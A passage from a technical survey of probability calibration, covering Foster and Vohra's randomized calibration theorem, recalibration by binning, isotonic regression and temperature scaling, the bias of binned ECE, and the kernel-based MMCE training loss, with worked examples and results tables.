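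*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which chooses the outcomes. Nature wins if the forecaster cannot randomize, but a forecaster who can randomize has a method that brings the reports and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, on every sequence of outcomes. The usual condition, as stated in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), is that Nature may see everything the forecaster does except the random draw. For example, Nature can know the probabilities that today's report will be 0.5 or 0.7, but it must choose the outcome without knowing which was drawn.

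*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that such a method exists. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomizing. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted report, and be nearly calibrated for the reason behind Dawid's theorem. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that the order of announcement does not matter if both sides may randomize. A forecaster who moves first, knowing nothing about Nature's strategy, can therefore guarantee an equally low expected error.

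### The method step by step

The minimax argument does not give a practical method, but Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives a very simple one. The steps below follow the slightly corrected version in Carvajal's *Statistical Calibration* (2009).

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and allow only their midpoints as reports. With five intervals, the reports are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
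2. For each report, keep a record of how often it rained. If the frequency is above the report's interval, the running error is the number of rainy days in excess of the interval's upper edge. If it is below, the running error is the shortfall from the lower edge.
3. If some report's frequency is inside its interval, or the forecaster has never used that report, use it today.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring reports such that the lower one has had too much rain and the upper one too little. Such a pair must exist. The frequency for 0.1 cannot be below its interval, which starts at 0, so it must be above. The frequency for 0.9 must likewise be below its interval, so the error changes sign somewhere between them.
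5. Pick one of the two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the other's running error.

Suppose that for every report, the frequency of rain is outside that report's interval. The forecaster has reported 0.5 on 100 days, and 66 were rainy, 6 more than that interval's upper edge of 0.6 allows. The forecaster has also reported 0.7 on 50 days, and 27 were rainy, 3 fewer than that interval's lower edge of 0.6 requires. Today the forecaster reports 0.7 with probability 6/9 and 0.5 with probability 3/9.

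A report of 0.5 increases its excess from 6 to 6.4 if it rains and reduces it to 5.4 if it stays dry. A report of 0.7 reduces its shortfall from 3 to 2.6 if it rains and increases it to 3.6 if it stays dry. Before the report, the squares of the excess and the shortfall add up to 45. Averaged over the random draw, that sum becomes 45.16 if it rains and 45.36 if it stays dry, so neither outcome increases it much. Without the draw, Nature could always choose the outcome that made the day's report look worse.

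The same cancellation happens every day. The expected sum of squared errors over all the reports grows by at most 2 a day, so the running errors grow roughly with the square root of the number of days. Divided by the number of days, they shrink to zero. With M permitted reports, the expected ECE after T days is at most 1/(2M) + √(2M/T), where the first term comes from the width of the intervals. For 50 reports and a million days, this bound is 0.02.

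On a fine grid, the two candidate reports are almost equal, so randomizing between them hides only the last digit of the forecast, as Foster describes it. Even if Nature knows the report almost exactly, it cannot prevent calibration. The method uses no meteorology and only compensates for its own earlier errors. Carvajal emphasizes that it learns nothing about the future from the past.

### Calibrated forecasts of an alternating sequence

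Foster and Vohra's survey illustrates how little calibration requires with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, where 1 means rain. The table compares three ways of forecasting the sequence over an even number of days.

| Forecast | Report, dry days | Report, rainy days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

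The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, even though it contains no information about the pattern. A listener can tell from the cautious forecast exactly which days will be rainy, but that forecast is the only one of the three with a calibration error.

An examiner could catch the constant forecaster by checking odd and even days separately. But if the weather repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, a constant 0.5 passes that check, because half the odd days and half the even days are rainy. The examiner would then need a rule that selects days by recent outcomes. The survey reports a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomizing forecaster can be calibrated simultaneously on the days selected by every such rule a computer could carry out, whatever the sequence.

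Extra checks force better forecasts. To pass a check on even days in the alternating sequence, the forecaster must eventually report probabilities near 1 on those days. But the forecaster can learn this from the record, so passing is not evidence that they understood the weather beforehand.

### Calibration as the absence of regret

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, prove their theorem by a different route, which connects calibration to the Brier score. They ask how much a forecaster would have saved in squared loss by replacing every past report of i with j, and call the saving regret. If the forecaster reported i on n occasions and the event happened with frequency f, the saving is

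n[(i − f)² − (j − f)²]

The best replacement is the permitted report closest to f. When f itself is permitted, switching to it lowers the total penalty by n(i − f)², which is the original report's whole contribution to the calibration term. The overconfident reporter in the running example would have lowered it by 500 × 0.05² = 1.25 points by changing every 0.95 to 0.9, and by another 1.25 by changing every 0.25 to 0.3. Dividing the total of 2.5 points by 1,000 questions gives the calibration term of 0.0025.

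Their method chooses each report at random, with probabilities that balance regret. For any report A, the probability of A times the total regret for switching from A to other reports equals the sum, over every other report B, of the probability of B times the regret for switching from B to A. This keeps every regret at or below √(2kT) after T forecasts with k permitted reports, so the regret per forecast goes to zero. The calibration error also goes to zero if the grid of permitted reports is fine enough.

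A calibrated forecaster therefore cannot lower its squared loss by relabelling its reports. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, extend this to every strictly proper loss and prove the converse, that a forecaster is calibrated if no relabelling lowers its expected loss. But relabelling changes all reports of the same value in the same way, so even the forecaster that always reports the base rate of 0.6 cannot lower its loss by relabelling.

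Freedom from regret is still useful to someone who acts on the forecasts. The 1997 paper proves that if two players repeatedly play a game, and each responds optimally to calibrated forecasts of the other's moves, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends a move to each player, and neither gains by departing from it.

### What passing a calibration test is worth

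A forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass the test on any sequence, so passing it is no evidence of knowledge. Unlike the base-rate reporter, this forecaster does not need to know the base rate, and there need not be a stable one. The theorem requires feedback after each forecast and a long record. Failing the test is still informative, because someone who reports 0.7 every day on the alternating sequence is making an error that a simple correction would remove. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a separate problem, in which forecasters know the true probabilities and misreport them.

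Replacing calibration with another pass-or-fail test does not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can randomize forecasts in a way that is just as likely to pass. Later work avoided this result, for example by restricting the kinds of outcome sequence that can occur, or by using tests that are easy to run but that no ignorant forecaster could pass without an impractical amount of computation.

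The theorem also applies to proper scores if the examiner uses them to judge a single forecaster. A log loss of 0.6 might be the best anyone could achieve on one sequence and very poor on another, and the examiner cannot tell which without knowing how predictable the events were. Foster and Vohra recommend using proper scores to compare two forecasters on the same events, which does not require that knowledge.

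## 2001 to 2019: Recalibration by binning and the information it discards

DeGroot and Fienberg's listener corrects a miscalibrated forecaster by replacing each report with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that report. This works only if reports recur. Weather forecasters who round to multiples of 0.1 often repeat a report, but a classifier's scores are continuous, so two cases rarely get the same score. Machine learning researchers solved this by grouping similar scores into bins and treating all the scores in a bin as the same, either to correct the scores or to measure how miscalibrated they were.

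### Histogram binning

In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, wanted usable probabilities from naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the attributes of a case as independent within each class. Real attributes tend to be correlated, so the classifier counts the same evidence several times and its scores end up too close to 0 or 1. It usually ranks cases well, though. Their method, now known as histogram binning, keeps the rough order of the scores and discards their values:

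1. Score a set of cases whose outcomes are known, and sort them by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins with equal numbers of cases. Zadrozny and Elkan used ten.
3. For each bin, record the range of scores and the fraction of cases in which the event happened.
4. For a new case, find the bin that contains its score and report that bin's fraction.

With most classifiers, step 1 needs cases the classifier did not train on, or the fractions will overfit. Zadrozny and Elkan thought separate cases were unnecessary for naive Bayes and reused the training set.

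They tested the method on a charity's mailing list, with 95,412 past donors for training and 96,367 for testing. About 5% of them gave again. A letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write to someone only if the probability of a gift times its expected size was more than that. (The Brier scores below are half of theirs, which add up both classes as Brier's did.)

| Forecast | Brier score | Profit on test set |
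|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, raw | 0.0506 | $9,531 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.0480 | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes, binned | 0.0476 | $14,642 |

The raw scores contained information about who would give, but they were so badly calibrated that the charity would have done better with the base rate. Binning made that information usable. The binned forecast's Brier score looks only trivially better than the base rate's, because most of the score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster here could remove, yet using the binned forecast instead of the base rate raised profit by a fifth.

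Zadrozny and Elkan acknowledged that binning makes the probabilities less detailed and loses the ranking of cases within a bin. A charity that could afford to write to only the most promising 2% of donors could not have used the binned probabilities to pick them out of the top tenth.

### Binned ECE as a yardstick

In 2015, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, measured the calibration of classifiers by sorting their reports into ten bins. For each bin they took the gap between the average report and the fraction of cases in which the event happened, and they weighted the gaps by the number of cases:

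binned ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) × |event frequency in bin − average report in bin|

where n is the number of cases in the bin and N is the total. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the formula to the confidence that a network gives its chosen answer, using 15 bins of equal width. Most of their image and text classifiers had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Their version became the standard one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the measure's wide acceptance as the reason for using it.

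Binned ECE compares the average report in each bin with the bin's accuracy, so opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose a model reports 0.65 for one group of answers and 0.75 for another group of the same size, and is right on 50% of the first and 90% of the second. Both reports are off by 0.15, so the population ECE is 0.15. But a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 would have an average report of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70%, so its gap would be zero. With 10 or 15 bins of equal width, the two reports fall into different bins and the evaluator gets the correct 0.15.

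Finer bins make such cancellation harder, but no fixed set of bins rules it out. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that for any set of bins and any model whose scores vary continuously from 0 to 1, some pattern of outcomes gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only understate the error. To test this in practice, they took a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, recalibrated it on 20,000 images, chose bins with 5,000 more and measured the error on another 25,000. With 15 bins the root mean square error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

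Sampling noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. The observed frequency in a bin of n cases differs from the true probability p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average, and binned ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. The informed reporter in the running example has a true ECE of zero, but its measured ECE would average about 0.014 on 1,000 questions and about 0.04 on 100.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias under realistic conditions, using the root mean square version of calibration error. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers to create artificial models with a known calibration error, then drew samples of different sizes from them. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, because their true error is zero and the estimate cannot go below zero. In a separate simulation,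 detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

The bias can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues asked which of three methods had the lowest error. Standard binned ECE matched their best estimate of the true answer for three classifiers, and a measure of their own matched it for seven. Their measure puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The best estimates came from fitted curves too, so the comparison depends on how well those curves describe the networks.

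For squared error, meteorologists also correct for noise by subtracting f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where f is the observed frequency and n is the number of cases in the bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this correction, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows with √B instead of B, where B is the number of bins. Estimates from bins with equal numbers of cases were less biased than those from bins of equal width in all of Roelofs and colleagues' comparisons, although *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found little difference between the two in question answering.

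An evaluator can also avoid bins by smoothing over neighbouring reports. In *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023), such an estimate from a few hundred images came close to the value from a full test set of 10,000. This is evidence that the estimate converges quickly, but weaker evidence that it converges to the true error. An older smoothing method did badly in Roelofs and colleagues' realistic simulations.

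### How much resolution pooling costs

Even a better estimate of ECE would not measure the resolution that recalibration by binning can discard. Resolution is the variance of the event frequencies across different reports, and it falls whenever a bin pools cases with different chances of the event.

Let q be the probability of the event given the original score. A forecaster who reported q would be calibrated, with a resolution equal to the variance of q. After pooling, the best available report for each bin is the average of q inside it. The law of total variance splits the original resolution into two parts:

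variance of q = variance of the bin averages + average variance of q within bins

The first part is the resolution that remains after pooling. Pooling loses the second part, which raises a calibrated forecaster's Brier score by exactly that amount. ECE is zero before and after.

For a miscalibrated forecaster, binning removes the calibration term but loses some resolution, and the loss can be larger than the gain. The reports of 0.65 and 0.75 have a Brier score of 0.1925. Replacing both with the bin's frequency of 0.7 reduces the true ECE from 0.15 to zero but raises the Brier score to 0.21. Correcting the two groups separately, to 0.5 and 0.9, would lower the score to 0.17.

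Binning often loses little resolution. Suppose calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and the variance inside a bin of width 1/B is 1/(12B²). So B equal-width bins keep 1 − 1/B² of the resolution, which is 0% for one bin, 75% for two and 99% for ten.

Using hundreds of bins would make the loss negligible, but it would leave fewer cases for estimating each bin's frequency. With N calibration cases divided equally among B bins, noise in the estimated frequencies adds about B/(6N) to the expected Brier score in this example. The table gives the loss from binning and the increase from noise for 1,000 calibration cases.

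| Bins | Resolution kept | Brier cost of pooling | Brier cost of noise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0836 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.0208 | 0.0004 | 0.0212 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 0.0000 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |

Setting the derivative of 1/(12B²) + B/(6N) to zero gives B = ∛N, so ten bins is the best choice for 1,000 cases. Naeini and colleagues also start from the cube root, based on earlier theory. Since the best number is uncertain in practice, they try many numbers of bins, from a tenth of the cube root to ten times it, and average the resulting forecasts with weights that depend on how well each set of bins explains the data.

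### Crowded scores

On easy tasks, most of a modern classifier's confidences are above 0.9. Roelofs and colleagues point out that most cases then fall into the top bin if the bins have equal width.

Suppose two equal groups of answers have calibrated reports of 0.999 and 0.91. Ten bins of equal width put both groups into the top bin, where histogram binning gives every answer 0.9545. ECE stays at zero. The Brier score rises only from 0.0414 to 0.0434, but the log loss rises from 0.155 to 0.185 nats, or 19%. The first group has 1 error per 1,000 answers and the second has 90. Someone who needs answers that are at least 99% reliable could use the whole first group before binning, but no answers afterward.

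Bins with equal numbers of cases adapt to where predictions crowd together, but they can fail badly when the event is rare. Recalibrating a classifier with 1,000 categories usually means solving 1,000 yes-or-no problems, such as "is this a beagle?", where the answer is yes for about one image in 1,000. With 15 equally filled bins, the top bin holds a fifteenth of the images. Even if it contained every beagle, only 15 in 1,000 of its images would be beagles, so no image could get a beagle probability above 0.015. A typical image would fall in the top bin for about 67 of the 1,000 categories, and those categories would have nearly the same probability, leaving little basis for choosing among them.

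### Recalibration that preserves the order

The alternative to bins is to fit a curve from scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration, has a single parameter, T. For a yes-or-no event, convert the report to its log odds, z = ln(r/(1 − r)), and replace it with

new report = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every report towards 0.5. The evaluator picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. For the overconfident reporter in the running example, T is about 1.33, which changes 0.95 to 0.901 and 0.25 to 0.304 and removes nearly all the calibration error. Different reports stay different, so the resolution does not change.

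With more than two categories, the network divides all its scores by T before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change its chosen answer, but two images with similar confidences can swap places in the confidence ranking because each confidence also depends on the scores of the other categories. The method's weakness is that a single T cannot fix errors that vary across the confidence scale. Its remaining error is also hard to measure because its outputs are continuous.

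Isotonic regression is more flexible. It finds the curve with the least squared error among all those that never go down as the score goes up. The usual algorithm starts with each case in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with lower scores has the higher event frequency. Suppose five answers, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them, and the new reports are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

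Isotonic regression is also a form of binning, but it uses the data to set the bin edges. Berta and colleagues proved that on the cases used for fitting, the result has zero calibration error and ranks right answers above wrong ones at least as well as the original scores did. It merges scores only where their ranking was mistaken or made no difference. In their experiment with a classifier of forest types, ordinary binning overfitted as the number of bins grew, whereas isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where log loss on new cases was lowest. Isotonic regression tends to report exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the score range, as in the example above, and a single wrong prediction at either value makes the log loss infinite. Berta and colleagues prevent this by smoothing the frequencies.

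Preserving the order of a classifier's scores is useful only if that order is right. Naeini and colleagues trained a linear classifier on simulated data that no straight line could separate. Its scores ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 50% of the time, no better than chance. Isotonic regression raised this to 65% and histogram binning to 84%. Histogram binning did better because it allows a middle bin to have a higher frequency of positives than the bins on either side.

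### Fitting a curve before binning

Kumar and colleagues combine curve fitting with binning so that an evaluator can verify the calibration of the reported probabilities. They fit a smooth curve to the calibration data and divide its outputs into bins with equal numbers of points. For each bin they report the average of the curve's values, whereas histogram binning reports the fraction of events. The curve's values within a bin are close together, while each outcome is either 0 or 1, so the average of the values is far less noisy than the fraction of events.

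If the chosen family of curves contains a well-calibrated one, the number of cases needed to reach a calibration error of ε with B bins grows roughly as B + 1/ε², compared with B/ε² for histogram binning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.02 with ten bins would take 2,510 cases instead of 25,000. With 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins, the method's error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and nearly five times lower on ImageNet. The advantage depended on having many bins; with few, histogram binning had the lower error in a CIFAR-10 test that considered only each image's top answer.

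The last step, binning the curve, still discards resolution. Kumar and colleagues proved that with equally filled bins and unlimited data, it can raise the Brier score by at most 2/B, where B is the number of bins. This bound is loose. For evenly spread scores and ten bins, it allows a rise of 0.2, but the actual rise is 0.0008. Binning slightly raises the Brier score but makes the calibration error measurable, which helps an evaluator who has to certify a model's calibration, while someone who only wants good probabilities has little reason to do it.

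### Measured losses on image classifiers

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on networks they had trained, recalibrating on held-out images and testing on separate ones. Two of their networks show how much the result depends on the number of categories.

| Network and method | ECE | Wrong answers | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 6.28% | 22.57% | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, histogram binning | 4.52% | 48.32% | 1.47 |
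| ImageNet, isotonic regression | 5.18% | 23.20% | 1.19 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 1.99% | 22.57% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 4.60% | 6.21% | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, histogram binning | 0.58% | 6.45% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, isotonic regression | 0.81% | 6.36% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.83% | 6.21% | 0.21 |

On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced ECE by more than a quarter, which looks like an improvement by that measure alone, but it more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Isotonic regression also lowered ECE and raised log loss, though it reduced accuracy only slightly.

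All three corrections helped on CIFAR-10. Histogram binning did best on ECE and temperature scaling did worst, but the order was reversed on log loss. The differences in ECE are too small to mean much on 10,000 test images, and temperature scaling has an advantage on log loss because it minimizes log loss directly. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) found a similar pattern with other networks. Histogram binning worked well on CIFAR-10, changed the probabilities too much on a version with 100 categories, and did worse than scaling methods on log loss.

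Accuracy shows the information lost to binning on ImageNet only because recalibrating each category separately can change the chosen answer. When a language model's answer is fixed and only its stated confidence changes, accuracy stays the same however much resolution the bins discard, so the evaluator needs a proper score to detect the loss.

Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020) reported the largest measured loss in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*. They chose bin edges to preserve as much mutual information as possible between the bin and the outcome. Mutual information is the resolution term of the log loss, so their method directly minimizes the loss from pooling. Its bins are narrow where the outcome is most uncertain and wide where it is nearly settled. They compared it with standard bins on an ImageNet network, using 25,000 images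 for calibration and 25,000 for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The calibration error in the table is the average gap across categories, counting only reports above each category's base rate.

| Bins | Information kept | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.33% | 0.84 | 0.0486 |
| Equal numbers of cases | 38% | 7.78% | 3.60 | 0.0016 |
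| Equal width | 78% | 78.52% | 1.52 | 0.1344 |
| Chosen to keep information | 97% | 80.27% | 0.85 | 0.0342 |

Equally filled bins ruined the classifier's accuracy but gave it by far the lowest calibration error of the four. Patel and colleagues sensibly left those bins out of their calibration comparison because the accuracy was so poor, but the calibration error alone would not have justified excluding them. The usual ECE for the top answer was less misleading here, rising from 0.036 to 0.061. But it also failed to reflect the loss of accuracy when they fitted a single set of equally filled bins for all categories from 1,000 images. Accuracy then fell to 5.02%, while the top answer's ECE was 0.0353, marginally better than the original network's 0.0357.

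Their own bins avoided nearly all of this damage. When all categories shared one set of bins, again fitted on 1,000 images, accuracy was 80.20%, log loss fell to 0.79, below the uncorrected network's, and the top answer's ECE fell to 0.020. Temperature scaling, fitted on the same number of images, left accuracy unchanged at 80.33% but raised that ECE to 0.044, so a method that preserves the order can still leave the probabilities wrong.

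## 2018: A kernel measure makes calibration error trainable

Binning and temperature scaling correct a network's reports after training. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, wanted the network to learn calibrated reports in the first place, so they added a calibration error to the loss that training minimizes. (Aviral Kumar is not the Kumar of *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.)

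They set out to reduce the overconfidence of large networks trained with log loss. Log loss is strictly proper, so minimizing it should produce calibrated reports. But a large network can get nearly all its training answers right, and its log loss then keeps falling as it raises its reports on those answers towards 1. It still makes mistakes on new questions, but now makes them with great confidence. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Late in training, its log loss on test images began to rise, entirely because of the images it misclassified, and its ECE rose as well.

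Adding binned ECE to the loss is not a workable remedy, because training needs a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network lowers the loss. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem. Suppose a network reports 0.499 for its wrong answers and 0.501 for an equal number of right ones. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both reports fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE is zero. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is about 0.5. Moving reports by 0.002 can therefore change the error by about 0.5, and the gradient on either side of the edge does not reflect this jump. Inside a bin, the gradient is the same for every report and has the same size whether the bin's gap is 0.01 or 0.4.

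### From test functions to pairs of answers

Write c = 1 if an answer is right and c = 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if c − r averages zero among the answers that share any given report r. For every function f of the report, it then follows that

E[(c − r) f(r)] = 0

because f(r) is constant among answers with the same report, so it only multiplies an average of zero. The converse is also true. If answers with reports near 0.8 are right only 70% of the time, a function that peaks at 0.8 and falls to zero on both sides makes the average negative. So a model is calibrated exactly when the equation holds for every continuous f.

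This suggests measuring miscalibration by the largest value that any f can give the left-hand side. Allowing every continuous function would be useless, though. As Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, explain, doubling f doubles the value, so the maximum is either zero or infinite. Kumar and colleagues limit f by means of a kernel, a function that measures how close two reports are. They chose the Laplacian kernel with a width of 0.4:

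k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′| / 0.4)

The kernel equals 1 for identical reports, 0.88 for reports 0.05 apart and 0.22 for reports 0.6 apart. The allowed functions are weighted sums of kernels centred on different reports, f(t) = Σ aᵢ k(rᵢ, t), with Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) no larger than 1, and limits of such sums. Multiples of these functions can approximate any continuous function, so they can detect any miscalibration.

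The maximum now has a closed form. The best f is proportional to g(t) = E[(c − r) k(r, t)], an average of the errors in which answers with reports near t count most. Substituting it gives the maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE:

MMCE² = E[(c − r)(c′ − r′) k(r, r′)]

where the expectation is over two answers drawn independently. On a batch of m answers, the estimate is

MMCE² = (1/m²) × sum over all i and j of (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) exp(−|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 0.4)

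Two answers with similar reports raise MMCE if their errors have the same sign and lower it if the signs differ. MMCE has no bin edges, so a small change in a report changes it only slightly.

For the overconfident reporter in the running example, the average error is −0.05 on the stronger half of the questions and +0.05 on the weaker half. Half of all pairs have both questions in the same half, and these contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 on average. The other pairs have one question from each half. Their reports are 0.7 apart, where the kernel is 0.174, so they contribute −0.0025 × 0.174 on average. Averaging the two contributions gives an MMCE² of 0.00103 and an MMCE of 0.032, compared with an ECE of 0.05. Kumar and colleagues proved that MMCE never exceeds ECE with this kernel.

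### Training with pairs

The training loss is log loss plus a constant times MMCE, with the constant chosen by cross-validation. It includes log loss because a calibrated model need not be accurate. The gradient of MMCE passes through the reported confidences but not through the choice of answer, so the MMCE term does not directly push the network towards right answers.

MMCE can counter overconfidence because it pairs answers. For example, a batch might have nine right answers with reports of 1 and one wrong answer with a report of 0.99. Lowering the nine reports would increase log loss. MMCE is 0.099, and it drops to zero if all ten reports move to 0.9. The right answers thus get lower reports because of a wrong answer elsewhere in the batch. The same dependence on other cases made a false report score better under ECE, but here it helps correct overconfidence.

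The effect requires wrong answers in the batch. If all the answers are right, MMCE is lowest when every report is 1, so minimizing it raises confidence, as minimizing log loss does. For a network that gets 99% of its training answers right, 28% of batches of 128 contain no mistakes, as do 78% of batches of 25. Kumar and colleagues used batches of 128 for most networks, 25 for one and 1,500 for another. Larger batches need more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, but training took at most 10% longer.

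They found that about 100 answers were enough and credited the estimate's fast convergence. Their theorem on convergence offers little support for that. For a batch of 128, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within 0.57 of the true MMCE, which is itself at most 1. The evidence that small batches suffice is that training with them worked. (A batch also pairs each answer with itself, which adds a small share of the Brier score to the squared estimate.)

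Because networks make fewer mistakes in training than on new questions, Kumar and colleagues also devised a weighted version that gives the right answers as a group the same weight as the wrong ones:

weighted MMCE² = average of r r′ k(r, r′) over pairs of wrong answers

+ average of (1 − r)(1 − r′) k(r, r′) over pairs of right answers

− 2 × average of (1 − r) r′ k(r, r′) over pairs of one right answer (r) and one wrong answer (r′)

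In most of the paper's results, "MMCE" refers to this weighted version, which measures calibration only when exactly half the answers are right, because the weights imitate a set of questions on which the model is right half the time. In the running example, where the model is right 60% of the time, the informed reporter's true probabilities get a weighted MMCE of 0.10. Reports of 0.86 and 0.22 get zero, although they are too low on both halves. A constant 0.5 also gets zero, and would even if training accuracy were 99%. The weighted term is better understood as restraining confidence, an effect that log loss counteracts.

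### Results on seven datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on photographs, news articles, film reviews and phone sensor readings. The table shows one network for each of the seven datasets they describe. "MMCE" means log loss plus the weighted term.

| Dataset | ECE, log loss | ECE, MMCE | ECE, log loss + temperature | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, MMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
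| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-32) | 19.6% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Birds | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 16.5% | 6.5% | 15.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 4.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Sentiment Treebank | 7.4% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Phone sensors | 7.6% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 89.4% | 90.3% |

MMCE lowered ECE in every comparison with log loss alone and hardly changed accuracy. The proper scores also improved, which is better evidence than stable accuracy that the lower ECE did not come simply from losing information. On CIFAR-100, for example, log loss on test images fell from 1.74 to 1.24 nats, slightly below the 1.26 from temperature scaling. Temperature scaling usually gave a lower ECE than MMCE, although it needs only one parameter and no retraining.

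The unweighted version, which unlike the weighted one is zero at calibration, helped much less. It reduced ECE only to 3.2% for the CIFAR-10 network and 15.8% for the 20 Newsgroups network. The weighted version had the lower ECE in six of seven comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to have come from limiting confidence rather than from the property that the theory establishes.

The paper's main argument against temperature scaling concerns very confident predictions. A hospital might skip manual screening only when a network's confidence exceeds 0.99, so it would want many such predictions, nearly all of them correct. The next table shows how ResNet-110, a larger CIFAR-10 network, performed by that standard.

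| Training or correction | Share of reports above 0.99 | Accuracy of those answers | ECE, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 89% | 97.7% | 4.6% |
| Log loss + temperature | 40% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| MMCE | 72% | 99.7% | 1.1% |
| Entropy penalty | 7% | 97.0% | 2.1% |

The entropy penalty rewards the network during training for spreading its probability over more categories. The paper's introduction presents the accuracies in the third column as confidences. Temperature scaling and MMCE had nearly the same ECE, but the MMCE network gave a usable report on 72% of images, compared with 40% for temperature scaling. This helps a user with a fixed threshold of 0.99. The advantage might shrink if the user could lower the threshold, because temperature scaling changes the confidences much more than their order. On 20 Newsgroups, MMCE failed the test because only 96.3% of its answers above 0.99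 were right.

MMCE performed less well in a later comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, who trained their own networks. On CIFAR-10 it raised ECE slightly, from 4.35% to 4.56% for ResNet-50 and from 4.41% to 5.08% for ResNet-110. On 20 Newsgroups it lowered ECE only from 17.9% to 15.5%, whereas temperature scaling lowered it to 2.4%, which suggests that the original paper's temperature for that network was a poor fit. Networks trained on the Brier score alone had a lower ECE than the MMCE networks in 10 of 11 cases. These results resemble the original paper's results for unweighted MMCE, so the class weights may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the new CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate, since MMCE has less effect when a batch contains few mistakes.

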